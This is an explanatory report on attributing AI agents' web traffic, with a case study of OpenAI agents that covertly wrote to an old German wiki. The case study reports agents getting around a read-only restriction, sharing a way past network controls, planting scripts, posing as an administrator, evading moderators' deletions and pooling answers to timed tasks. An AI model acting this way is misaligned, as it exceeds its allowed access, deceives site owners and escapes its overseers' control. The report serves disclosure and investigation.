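# Tracing the network activity of autonomous AI agents across websites and cloud hosts

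## What a web request shows about its sender

An autonomous AI agent is an AI model running in a loop with tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out a task without step-by-step human direction. When an agent fetches a page, fills in a form or attacks a server, it leaves traces on machines that belong to several parties. Tracing the agent means using them to identify the organisation that ran it, the model inside it and, where possible, the particular copy that acted. During 2026, security researchers and affected companies tried to do this for several incidents, most of which they attributed to agents of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

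The work usually starts with an access log, the file in which a web server records each request it receives. An invented entry looks like this:

```
203.0.113.24 - - [12/Mar/2026:09:41:07 +0000] "GET /tables/beds.csv?ref=heron-4417 HTTP/1.1" 200 48213 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 (X11; Linux x86_64) AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko) Chrome/131.0.0.0 Safari/537.36"
```

Apache's *Log Files*, part of the manual for a widely used web server, explains this layout field by field. The number at the start is the source address, the internet address from which the connection reached the server. The two hyphens stand for a missing identity check, which servers almost never perform, and a missing login name, which appears only if the site asks for a password. The next field is the time at which the server received the request. The first quoted part is the visitor's request to fetch ("GET") a file of hospital-bed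 figures. The code 200 means that the server complied, and 48,213 is the size in bytes of what it sent back. The next field is for the page from which the visitor followed a link, but this visitor reported none. The long text at the end is the user-agent string, which names the software that the visitor claims to use, here the Chrome browser on a Linux machine.

Some of these fields are much more trustworthy than others. The server writes the time, the code and the size, so a visitor cannot falsify them from outside, although a badly set clock can make the time wrong. The visitor writes the request line, but it still records what the visitor asked for. When a visitor submits a form, a log in this format records the submission but not the text entered.

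The user-agent string is easy to fake. Even ordinary browsers often hide their true software on purpose to get past crude server checks, according to *User-Agent Client Hints*, a draft standard from WICG, a community group of browser engineers. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) put up 20 websites, questioned 18 commercial chatbots about them, and found that many of the chatbots fetched pages while posing as a person's browser. Some rotated through several generic strings. Outsiders can also use a known bot's name, and Nottingham (2026) points out in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* that a site may then punish the wrong bot. So the Chrome string in the invented entry is no evidence that a person made the request, and a string naming an AI company's bot would be only a hint that the company sent it.

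The source address is much harder to forge. Most web traffic uses a protocol called TCP, which opens each connection with an exchange of three messages, described in *Sequence Number Attacks* (Bellovin, 1996). The client sends a message containing a number, the server replies to that message's source address with a second number, and the client must acknowledge the second number before the connection opens. If the sender gave a false address, the reply goes to the real holder of that address, and the sender has to guess the server's 32-bit number. If the number is truly unpredictable, each guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being right. Early software often chose predictable numbers, and *Defending against Sequence Number Attacks* (Gont and Bellovin, 2012) specified a way to generate numbers that are harder to guess. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Improving TCP's Robustness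 to Blind In-Window Attacks* explains that the protection is weaker for connections that stay open a long time, because an outsider has more chance of slipping forged data into them. This matters little when downloading one file, because the forger would not receive the file anyway.

However, a sender can easily use another machine's address. According to Apache's manual, if a proxy stands between the visitor and the server, the log will contain the proxy's address. Many sites also sit behind a proxy or load balancer of their own, and Apache offers a module that replaces the connection's address with one reported in a request header. A sender can write a false address in a header, so the logged address is then only as reliable as the site's rule about whose headers it accepts.

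### From an address to an organisation

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority hands out large blocks of internet addresses to five regional registries. These supply local registries, which in turn supply their own customers (Housley, 2013, *Internet Registry System*). *WHEREIS* (2026), a study of how address registrations relate to geography, gives the "/8", or about 16.8 million addresses, as a typical size for the blocks the Authority hands out under the older addressing system.

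Anyone can look up the registered holder of an IP address. According to ARIN's *Registry Data Description*, which covers the North American registry, the records include the organisation, its contact people, its address blocks and, in some cases, customers who hold addresses through a provider. If a company has its own block, an investigator may need only this look-up.

Some companies also publish lists of the IP addresses their bots use. OpenAI documents four bots, including GPTBot, which collects material for training, and ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. Each has its own user-agent string and address file. A site owner who sees "GPTBot" in the log can check the address against the file. A match on both is strong evidence that the request came from OpenAI's bot, since anyone can copy the string but few people can send from the address. However, the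 lists cover only the bots a company has chosen to declare, and an agent working from a command line on a rented machine doesn't have to use any of them. A match with ChatGPT-User also identifies only OpenAI's fetching service, not the person or program that asked it to fetch the page.

Sites sometimes try a third method, reverse DNS, which looks up the host name that an address's holder has given it. Nottingham (2025), in *Web Bot Auth*, lists addresses, user-agent strings and reverse DNS as the usual ways to identify automated visitors and says that all three have deficiencies. For a machine in the cloud, the host name is often a generic one assigned by the cloud company, which gives no information beyond the registry entry.

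The main obstacle to identifying who runs an agent from its IP address is that agents commonly run on machines rented from a cloud provider such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Web Services. Looking up the address then identifies the provider but not the customer. The analytics vendor Mapp notes in *Limits of AI traffic identification in web analytics* that AI companies share this infrastructure with thousands of legitimate services. The investigators behind collusion.wiki studied a German wiki where agents posted messages in 2026. They traced some readers to address blocks registered to OpenAI, but nearly all the agents' edits came from Azure, which by itself fitted OpenAI or one of its customers equally well. The cloud provider's customer records can usually settle such a question, but outsiders cannot see them.

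Many machines can also share one egress address, the address from which a network's outgoing traffic appears to come. The gateway at the edge of the network replaces each machine's internal address with the shared one, gives the connection a port number, and records which machine had which port and when. This practice spread as IPv4 addresses, the older type, ran out. *Logging Recommendations for Internet-Facing Servers* (Durand, Gashinsky and colleagues, 2011) warned that a shared address alone would no longer identify a customer. It recommended that servers also log the source port and the time, accurate to the second, because some gateways reassign a port almost immediately.

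The invented log entry has no source port because the standard Apache format has no field for one. *Approaches to Address the Availability of Information in Criminal Investigations*, an IETF draft on the problems this causes police, reports that servers do not routinely log source ports. If a hundred agents shared the address 203.0.113.24 that morning, even a fully cooperative network owner might be unable to tell which of them fetched the file without the port.

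Counting IP addresses does not give a count of agents, because a thousand agents may share one egress address and a single operator may use hundreds. Whoever ran an agent campaign against the AI search company Perplexity rotated through about 290 proxy addresses, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026).

### Five levels of attribution

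A trace's level of attribution is how far it reaches. It may stop at the cloud host, the operator, the model, the run or the individual agent, and each level requires a different kind of evidence.

The cloud host is the easiest thing to identify about a sender. Anyone with the access log can do it by looking up the source address in a registry.

The operator is whoever runs the agent, which could be the company that trained the model, one of its customers, or an outside tester. To establish who that is, an investigator needs the cloud provider's tenant records, an IP address in a block that belongs to the operator, or the operator's own admission. Without any of these, the investigator has to infer the operator from circumstantial evidence, such as what the activity must have cost and who would have wanted the data. Such inferences can be good, but a customer with a large budget may look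 much like the company that trained the model.

The model has to be identified separately, because the operator may not be its developer. A customer can rent machines from one company and send prompts to a model that another company hosts. The website receives a connection from the rented machine, but the traffic between that machine and the model goes over a different connection that doesn't pass through the website. The best evidence of which model was used is therefore the developer's record of prompts and replies. An agent's own statement about which company made it is some evidence, but an operator can instruct a model to adopt any name, and a person can type the same words.

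A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to shutdown. Identifying a run requires the operator's internal records. According to Microsoft's documentation for one of its agent services, every logged event carries an agent identifier, an agent name and a trace identifier, which links the events in one chain of work. An ordinary web request contains none of this information. Proposed cryptographic signatures would let a site verify who sent a request, but they would not necessarily identify the run.

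The individual agent is the finest level of identification. An agent can start other agents to do parts of its task, so one run may have several agents using the network at once, perhaps from the same machine. Telling them apart requires the transcript, which is the developer's or tester's record of what each agent read, reasoned and did.

Investigators can reach these levels out of order. For example, a message on a public page may point to a particular developer's model while the IP address it came from leads only to a proxy, so investigators have stronger evidence about the model than about the host.

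Traffic alone seldom reveals intent. The invented entry is equally consistent with an agent doing exactly what its operator asked, an agent whose operator had forbidden it to use that site, and a security test run with the site's consent. Repeated attempts to get past a refusal show persistence, but not whether a person ordered it. The transcript is better evidence because it includes the instructions and the agent's reasoning. In the wiki case, only OpenAI held that reasoning.

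### Why agents are harder to trace than crawlers or intruders

Operators of ordinary crawlers, such as those of search engines, mostly want sites to recognise them. Nottingham observes that bot operators have a reason to be open about what they do, because openness encourages sites to let their bots in, and that bots need stable addresses to build a reputation. Even with this cooperation, the BBC said in slides for an IETF meeting that identifying bots accurately is difficult and takes a lot of manual work.

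Human intruders want to hide, but they have habits, such as keeping certain hours, returning to tools they know, and reusing an account or a password when they are tired. Investigators can use these habits to link one break-in to another, and each link reduces the number of possible suspects.

The same method is harder to apply to agents because an operator can start hundreds of copies of one model and shut each down when its task ends. The machine may be deleted at the same time, and the cloud provider may soon give its address to another customer. Copies given the same task may also try the same pages in much the same order and phrase their messages alike. This similarity can help show that traffic has a common source, but it does little to identify which copy did what. It also makes traffic harder to attribute to an operator, because two unrelated operators using the same model may produce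 traffic that looks like the work of one.

Agents that write to a public page often sign with names they have made up. Two copies can choose the same name, one copy can use several, and no outside register links a name to a run. A long list of names therefore shows that there was a lot of activity, but gives only a rough idea of how many agents produced it.

### Who holds which evidence

Agents sometimes reach a website through a relay, a third-party service that fetches a page on someone's behalf, so the target sees the service's address. Services built for other purposes can act as relays. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, found agents sending requests through a scanner meant for checking suspicious links. A follow-up a week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), described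 agents using a Portuguese web archive's page-saving feature in the same way. A relay adds a step to every trace, because the target's log identifies only the relay, and investigators need the relay's records to go further. In the scanner case, the researchers could connect at least some of the activity to swarms that others had attributed to OpenAI. The investigators use "swarm" to mean many agents that work on similar tasks and share information.

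The evidence therefore lies in up to four places, usually under four different owners.

| Where the evidence lies | What can be seen there | What cannot be seen there |
|---|---|---|
| Target site | Source address, time, page requested, claimed software, what the server sent back; text that visitors posted, if the site stores it | The tenant behind a cloud address; the sender behind a relay; the model; the reason for the visit |
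| Relay | The address or account that used the service, the page it asked for, the time, often a copy of the result | The tenant behind that address; what the agent did with the result |
| Cloud provider | Which tenant held an address at a given time; when the machine started and stopped; which addresses it contacted, if the provider keeps such records | Normally, the pages requested over encrypted connections; the agent's task and reasoning, if the model runs elsewhere |
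| Developer | For its own agents, the full transcript; for customers' agents, the prompts and replies that passed through its service, as long as it keeps them | What happened inside the target's server; whatever a customer's software did without reporting it back to the model; agents that use other companies' models |

The developer's row does not apply when an operator runs a downloadable model on its own machines, because the developer then has no record. Records can also disappear from any of the four. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining one set of incidents using only public data. They found that some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, and they could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data.

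An investigator needs a matching key to join two of these records. A matching key is a feature that appears in both, such as a rare string, a name or a time. Suppose a developer searches its transcripts for "heron-4417", the end of the invented request, and finds an agent composing a request for that exact path at 09:41:06, one second before the server logged it. The string is unusual, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it links the server's log entry to one agent in one run. If the agent had requested a file with a common name, such as "/tables/beds.csv", the developer might have found forty copies of the agent fetching it for the same task within the same minute. A difference of a few seconds between the two clocks could then lead the developer to pick the wrong copy.

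## The German wiki and its public edit log

In May and June 2026, AI agents wrote thousands of messages to one another on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The site was about 25 years old and had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Four researchers came across the messages in late August. On 4 September, Von Arx, Byrd, Kitts and Larsen (2026) reported about 18,000 posts in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* and attributed them to agents that OpenAI was running internally. About 17,000 of the posts were edits to DseWiki, and the rest were on other wikis.

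The researchers had no access to OpenAI's transcripts, so they had to work out the source from what the wiki made public. OpenAI confirmed a day later that the agents were its own. The case is useful for judging the method because readers can compare the argument from public traces with the answer from the company that held the records.

### How the researchers found the agents

The search began after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The researchers wanted to know whether other agents had left traces on the web, and asked where an agent could write if its operator allowed it only to read. Web software is supposed to use one kind of request to fetch a page and another to change something, but some old programs accept changes through either.

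In *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that they next asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, which kinds of software had this weakness. Its answer included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. When they asked for well-known examples, the second wiki it listed was UseModWiki, a wiki program whose version 1.0 came out in 2003. DseWiki appears to run on UseModWiki or one of its offshoots. In Willison's view, OpenAI had assumed that a request to fetch a page could never alter a website, but the agents knew which old wikis were exceptions.

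The researchers then had to decide whether AI agents had written the posts. They told Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that the posting was too fast for any human and that the posts focused intensely on the sort of technical questions that AI companies use to train and test models. The users also called themselves and each other agents. Speed alone would not have ruled out ordinary spam programs, which are also fast, and the pages looked like spam to the site's administrator. But the users also asked each other for the answer to a timed question, which spam programs don't usually do.

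According to the posts, each agent received a series of questions, usually five, to answer by looking things up on the web. In one example the agent believed it had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question. A long wait followed, in some cases of more than 43 minutes, and then the agent had only about a minute for each new question. It did not know what the later questions would be, but many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that found the right wiki page could prepare its answers during the wait. One question concerned tobacco use in the United States in 1990. Some agents compressed parts of a large American dataset on colleges and spread them over several wiki pages for others to use.

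Agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May and first succeeded in editing DseWiki on 24 May. At first they posted lists of useful links. According to Willison's timeline, a moderator noticed and cleaned up on 2 June. Activity jumped on 16 June, and over the next seven days the agents made around 13,000 edits, an average of one every 47 seconds. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* gives the researchers' estimate that the administrator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. On 19 June one agent noticed that the deletions were in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name would come last. The next day an agent posted a way around one of OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claimed that it had worked.

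Addresses connected with OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents stopped editing on 22 June, after making edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. They returned only on 1 and 2 July, for a short burst of edits on a different topic.

### Why this site was unusually easy to trace

Most sites keep their access logs private, so an outsider has to ask the owner where a post came from. DseWiki publishes the source address of each edit. It also publicly logs the addresses of people who only read its pages, and the researchers warned their readers about this. An outsider could therefore see what an agent wrote, which address it wrote from and which addresses later opened the page.

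The wiki's edit history also keeps every edit of more than 64 characters, even after a moderator deletes the page, so the clean-up in June hid the agents' pages but left most of the evidence in place. Fractal, another wiki the agents used, keeps edits of more than 100 characters. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from these histories, removed personal information and published the result. Willison turned it into a searchable database on the same day.

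The published dataset contains only the edits that the researchers judged to be the work of agents, along with moderators' deletions of them. Anyone can therefore look through it for human edits included by mistake, but checking whether the researchers missed any agents requires going back to the wiki.

### Testing the clues

There are at least three possible explanations. OpenAI may have run the agents itself. An outside customer may have run them, using OpenAI's models and machines rented from Microsoft Azure. Or an impostor may have used other software and made the traffic look like OpenAI's. Some clues are much better than others for distinguishing between these explanations.

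Of the roughly 17,000 edits on DseWiki, 98.5% came from Azure addresses. OpenAI trains and serves its models on Azure and other cloud providers, and the researchers describe it as the leading AI company that relies on Azure most. The addresses therefore make OpenAI a more likely source than a rival developer with its own data centres. But without Microsoft's customer records, nobody can tell from the addresses whether the edits came from OpenAI or from a customer or an impostor who rented the same machines.

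The researchers also found 197 edits from other hosts, including Amazon Web Services and DigitalOcean, and from Tor, a network that hides a user's address by passing traffic through several volunteers' machines. If 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Azure, about 255 should have come from elsewhere, and rounding does not seem to explain the whole gap. The remaining edits may have come from addresses that the researchers could not assign to a host, or the two figures may be based on different counts. A Tor address does not show where an edit originated, so those edits can only be linked to the other agents by their text.

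#### What the agents called themselves

The agents used more than 3,700 different names, and about half, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", suggested a connection with OpenAI. Anyone can easily sign a post with another company's name, so how strong this evidence is depends on whether someone had a reason to fake the connection.

The posts are unlikely to be the work of an impostor trying to embarrass OpenAI. Such a person would presumably have wanted an audience, but the posts sat on a dormant wiki for about three months until the researchers went looking. They were also full of census-style figures and tips for answering timed questions, which would be odd to fake at such length. This argument depends on a guess about what an impostor would want.

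The names are much weaker evidence that the operator was not a customer, because an agent's description of itself is mainly evidence about its model. A model that learned in training that OpenAI made it can identify itself that way wherever it runs, including on a customer's machine. The word "researcher" might have come from the operator's instructions, or the agent might have chosen it to suit a research task.

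Copies of one model with similar instructions tend to choose names in similar ways, so the 3,700 names are not independent pieces of evidence. After the first few dozen names containing "OpenAI", another thousand add very little evidence.

The dates in the names could mislead an investigator too. "OAIResearchMar26" looks like the label of an agent that ran on 26 March, two months before the first edit to DseWiki. The researchers concluded that the operator had told each agent it was running on a different, randomly chosen date, and that the agents used these dates to tell one another apart. Someone who searched OpenAI's logs from 26 March would find nothing useful. Searching the agents' instructions for that date could still help match the name to an agent, because the false date should appear there.

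#### Fetches from OpenAI's own service

Within several minutes of an edit from Azure, requests for the same page usually arrived from the addresses that OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT-User, its page-fetching service. In June the wiki received 380,901 requests from those addresses, an average of nearly nine a minute. A few may have come from people who asked ChatGPT about German programming, but there can't have been many, because almost nobody used the wiki.

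The timing of the requests makes them stronger evidence than the names, because a writer can put any name in a post, but a request from one of OpenAI's addresses has to pass through OpenAI's systems. An impostor could have asked ChatGPT to open each page shortly after writing it, but doing this hundreds of thousands of times would have required a large amount of automated access to OpenAI's products.

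For the same reason, the fetches do little to show whether OpenAI or a real customer ran the agents. An outside operator whose agents had OpenAI's browsing tool could produce the same pattern of edits from rented Azure machines and reads from OpenAI's fetching service.

#### Visits from OpenAI's offices, and the sudden stop

From 21 June, 13 new addresses in blocks registered to OpenAI visited the wiki, and the researchers linked them to the company's San Francisco headquarters. Unlike the fetching service, these visitors moved between pages as people do. The researchers attributed another 42 addresses to OpenAI employees because the browsing was very similar. Visits from 33 of the addresses on 26 June, after the edits had stopped, made up 30% of all the page views that the researchers attributed to people at OpenAI.

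These figures count addresses, so they do not show how many people looked at the wiki. In the timeline of 4 September, the researchers wrote "OpenAI-related IP addresses", which they later changed to "OpenAI employee IP addresses". The first wording is safer because a registry entry can show only that a connection came from the company's network. The conclusion that an employee made the connection rests on the browsing pattern. That conclusion is probably right, but it is less certain for the 42 addresses identified by similar behaviour than for the 13 in OpenAI's own blocks.

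If OpenAI was running the agents, the sequence is easy to explain: staff found out, looked at the wiki and stopped the runs. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the researchers interpret it this way. If a customer was running them, OpenAI's staff might have investigated the misuse, opened the same pages and suspended the customer's account. The sequence is hardest to explain if an impostor with no connection to OpenAI was running them, because the staff would have needed some other reason to visit an obscure German wiki. The impostor could have watched the public log and stopped when OpenAI's addresses appeared, but that would have required a very elaborate plan.

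The edits may also have stopped because a batch of tasks ended on 22 June, or because the moderator's deletions made the wiki less useful. If OpenAI did shut the agents down, the edits of 1 and 2 July show that either it missed some or a later set of runs found the same wiki.

#### OpenAI or one of its customers?

Most of the evidence so far points to OpenAI's models but doesn't show who operated them. The researchers had a few arguments that directly address who the operator was.

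OpenAI's coding product, Codex, gives customers machines in the cloud, but according to the researchers, customers cannot start them with a program, and nobody could have started so many by hand. If so, either OpenAI or a customer who had rented Azure machines separately ran the agents. The researchers also thought an outside actor would have had to spend an unusual amount to keep so many agents running for six weeks. They could not find the tasks in any public evaluation, although the format strongly resembled an artificial exercise for training or testing a model.

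The researchers based their remaining argument on agents that tried to plant scripts in the wiki's pages and posed as one of its administrators. The researchers believed the protections on the models OpenAI sells to customers would probably have blocked at least one of these attempts, so they took the attempts as a sign that the agents' models were running without those protections.

These arguments point to OpenAI as the operator, but none rules out a customer. Some companies build training exercises for AI developers, and such a company would have the money, the unpublished tasks and a reason to run them thousands of times. Safeguards also fail sometimes. An intermediate possibility is a contractor running tests for OpenAI with models that OpenAI supplied without the usual protections. Its traffic might look the same from outside, even though the operator would be a different company.

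### How dependent clues overstate confidence

Bayes' rule can combine clues like these. One starts with a probability for each explanation, multiplies it by the chance of seeing the clue if that explanation were true, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The numbers in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Invented numbers | Inside OpenAI | Outside customer | Impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
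| Starting probability | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of visits from OpenAI's offices | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Chance of a sudden stop, ignoring the visits | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a sudden stop once the visits have happened | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

If an investigator treats the visits and the stop as independent clues, the calculation for "inside OpenAI" is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.10. For the customer it is 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.005, and for the impostor 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0001. After rescaling, "inside OpenAI" is about 95% likely, the customer about 5% and the impostor about 0.1%.

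But the visits and the stop are not independent, because staff who find a problem are likely both to look at it and to end it. Once we know that staff were looking, a sudden stop is likely under either of the first two explanations, so the right number for the stop is the one in the bottom row. "Inside OpenAI" now gets 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.18, the customer gets 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.035, and the impostor gets 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.0004. The probabilities become about 84%, 16% and 0.2%. The investigator's odds for OpenAI over a customer have fallen from 20 to 1 to about 5 to 1 on the same evidence.

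The error grows quickly with each added clue of the same kind. If the investigator counted the 33 addresses of 26 June as a third independent clue, again with chances of 0.50 and 0.10, the odds would rise to 100 to 1. But those visits probably happened because people inside the company told one another about the wiki, so they add little evidence beyond the first visits.

A clue with a different cause provides much stronger evidence. Suppose that, regardless of what the office visitors did, the unpublished tasks and the apparent lack of safeguards together have a probability of 0.40 if OpenAI ran the agents and 0.10 under either of the other explanations. Multiplying these into the corrected figures brings the probability of "inside OpenAI" back up to about 95%. The careless calculation gave the same figure, but this one rests on evidence that is at least roughly independent.

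In the real case, the names and the fetches overlap in a similar way. Both are to be expected when someone uses an OpenAI model, so together they are strong evidence that the model was OpenAI's but rather weak evidence that OpenAI was the operator. The researchers' conclusion was correct, but the number of clues made the case for it look somewhat stronger than it was.

### What the log could not show

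The wiki preserved what the agents wrote but not their reasoning. An agent that posted an answer may have realized that this broke its operator's rules, or it may have treated the wiki as just another tool. The researchers say OpenAI's record of the agents' reasoning would probably reveal much more about the agents' motives.

The log also did not show whether the agents were in training or under evaluation, which affects how their behaviour can be explained. Willison wondered how so many agents had found the same obscure wiki and suggested that training might be the reason. If agents that used the wiki scored well, training could have reinforced the habit, and later copies would have gone there without having to discover it first. In an evaluation the model does not normally change between runs, so the agents would have needed another way to find the wiki. Willison hoped that OpenAI would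 say whether training had reinforced the habit.

The researchers thought the exercise was a web-research task. The questions about tobacco, wages and colleges fit that account much better than the one in Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), which described the exercise as probably a test of the agents' hacking abilities. The agents did look for security weaknesses, but they seem to have done so to get answers or keep their pages online.

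Outsiders also could not match an edit to a run, because many agents were working on identical questions at the same time. OpenAI probably could, because some of the agents' page names were long and unusual enough to use for matching.

If an agent posted a page shorter than 64 characters on DseWiki, or 100 on Fractal, and somebody later deleted it, no copy remains in the wiki's history. The researchers say that only a few pages are missing. But a bare answer to a question or a brief signal to another agent could easily fit into 64 characters, so the surviving record probably contains too few of the shortest messages.

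### What OpenAI said

Reuters asked OpenAI for comment before the researchers published their report. A spokesperson replied that the company was "unable to meaningfully respond" to a report it had not been able to review, and said that Reuters and the researchers had both refused to share it. The company also denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It said that the German activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and so would not have belonged in a report on that attack. It disputed the view of Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, that the agents' tampering with the wiki amounted to attempted hacking.

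OpenAI did not explicitly admit that the agents were its own, but it is hard to see how it could have ruled out a connection with Hugging Face without knowing something about them. After publication, OpenAI told TechCrunch that it was reviewing the report, and Gulf News noted that the company had still not confirmed the agents were its own.

OpenAI confirmed the incident on Saturday 5 September in a post on X, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full. OpenAI referred to "the 'wiki incident,' where our agents wrote to several internet sites", and said it had considered this "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". Misalignment is the industry's word for AI behaviour that departs from what people intended. OpenAI also said that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting such events, and promised to publish a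 framework in the following weeks.

OpenAI's phrase "our agents" settles the main question of whose agents they were, since a company would hardly describe a customer's agents that way while accepting blame for them. Most of the smaller questions remain open. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported in *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki* that OpenAI had confirmed only the origin of the activity and had not commented on the details in the researchers' analysis. OpenAI did not name the model, give the number of runs or say whether they were part of training. It also did not list the "several internet sites" it mentioned, and within days Axios reported in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) that volunteers were finding more.

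OpenAI also did not say when it had found out. In *OpenAI acknowledges agents' misuse of German wiki* (2026), Reuters reported that it had asked the company what it had known and why it had waited, and had received no immediate reply. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". The office visits began on 21 June, nearly eleven weeks before publication. These accounts are compatible if some employees saw the wiki in June and senior officials heard about it later, but the log does not record who told whom.

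The outside review of the Hugging Face attack could not fill the gap because it concentrated on 7 to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents from training, according to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) accuses OpenAI of a cover-up because it omitted the wiki from both its technical report of 26 August and its reply of 31 August to questions from Congress, one of which he thinks plainly covered the wiki. OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a research finding of a kind it had already described in general terms. Both accounts may be partly true, since OpenAI could have sincerely misclassified the incident and also found the classification convenient.

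On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but would not say when. The date would have shown whether OpenAI told a regulator before the researchers published. Nolan notes that the EU's AI Act gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe.

OpenAI introduced the promised disclosure process on 16 September and disclosed six further incidents. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes these as the first reports under the new framework. Any employee can now refer a suspected incident to the company's safety and alignment teams. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they are ready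 for disclosure and within twelve if they need a minor investigation. More complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties, as the DseWiki case did.

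## The search for more sites, and how many remain unfound

Outsiders began looking for more sites on 4 September, the day the researchers published their report on DseWiki. The researchers had also released the agents' posts, which gave the searchers a useful starting point. The same day, Willison passed on a list of other wikis that the agents might have used, including one about the philosophy of games. A reader commenting on *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* pointed to a link shortener run by Vanderbilt University. A link shortener creates a short web address that redirects to a longer one. Another reader set up a server on Discord, a chat service, to coordinate the search.

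Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases in the posts. Within a few hours he was sharing sites that the report had not mentioned. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer Discord group that soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios. Most of these finds were only a handful of posts, and nobody had independently confirmed much of the material.

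On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman compared the findings of six investigators or groups in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Three had posted their results on social media, and three shared them privately with Reuters. The reporters could not verify every claim, but everyone they spoke to thought the agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed sites. Most investigators had found the same core of wikis, text-storage sites and link shorteners, including one run by the University of Toronto. The university said it was looking into the matter, and Vanderbilt did not reply.

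### How investigators matched new sites to the wiki

Investigators connected strange posts on old websites with the German wiki by looking for identical strings of data, similar usernames, close timestamps and the same obscure research questions, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed*.

A key's usefulness depends mainly on how rare it is. Suppose agents wrote on 20 pages out of a million, and investigators search all million for a feature found on all 20. If one ordinary page in 10,000 also has the feature by chance, the search returns the 20 real pages and about 100 unrelated ones, so only a sixth of the hits are right. If the feature occurs by chance on only one page in 100 million, the search will almost certainly return just the 20 real pages. Volunteers therefore need rarer keys as they search more of the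 web.

Identical strings are usually the best key for linking sites because they can be extremely rare. But thousands of people might link to the same government dataset, so finding that link on two sites is weak evidence that the sites are connected. The agents, however, often reached such data through several intermediary services and wrote the whole route as one long address, which two strangers are very unlikely to compose independently. Even a match on such an address shows only that the two texts are connected, since one agent may have copied the other's text, or both may have copied it from a third page.

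Names vary much more in their value as evidence. "OAIResearchMar26" is odd enough that finding it on another wiki would be good evidence of a link. "OpenAIResearcher" is much weaker evidence, because a person or an unrelated agent could easily think of it. The absence of a matching name is not strong evidence against a link, since the agents made up thousands of names on DseWiki alone.

Timestamps are weakest as evidence for the periods when the agents were most active. During the week from 16 June, the agents edited DseWiki about once every 47 seconds. If those edits fell at random moments, an unrelated post elsewhere on the web would have had about a 92% chance of falling within a minute of one. Someone created the suspicious Vanderbilt links that week, on 18 June between 15:28 and 16:40 UTC, so the match in time adds almost no evidence. The links' targets are more informative, because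 they include map data for Massachusetts and a file on the US financial regulator's website, which the link reached through a page-fetching service.

Timing is more useful on a site that has been quiet for years, where a burst of edits in the same few weeks needs explaining. It can also rule out posts from long before the agents existed. But investigators can't treat the dates of the DseWiki activity as firm limits. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the original researchers, said the new finds pointed to agent activity both before and after the period in their report (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

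The obscure questions are useful for finding more sites when they appear in an unusual setting. Nolan reports that agents exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites while working on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. Many people look up cancer figures for Iowa, but very few do so by leaving each other notes on a public text-sharing site. If the same page also contained figures for tobacco use in 1990, coincidence would be even less likely. A shared question links two groups of agents to the same task, but the groups may have had different operators. If a supplier sold one exercise to several AI developers, all of their agents might ask about Iowa.

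The four keys link a new site to OpenAI only through DseWiki, where OpenAI has admitted that its agents wrote, so the attribution is only as strong as the match between the new site and DseWiki. Some investigators also traced activity to Microsoft Azure addresses, but OpenAI's customers can rent Azure machines too. Axios reported that the volunteers had not yet traced most of the Swarmchasers' sites to any company. Although they could read the agents' posts, they could not tell who was running the agents.

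### What each count includes

The investigators' totals differ partly because they were counting different things.

| Who counted | Sites | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit | 18 | Previously undisclosed sites that the agents used between May and July |
| Von Arx's group, which found the German wiki | 23 | Previously unreported sites with finds that the group thought credible |
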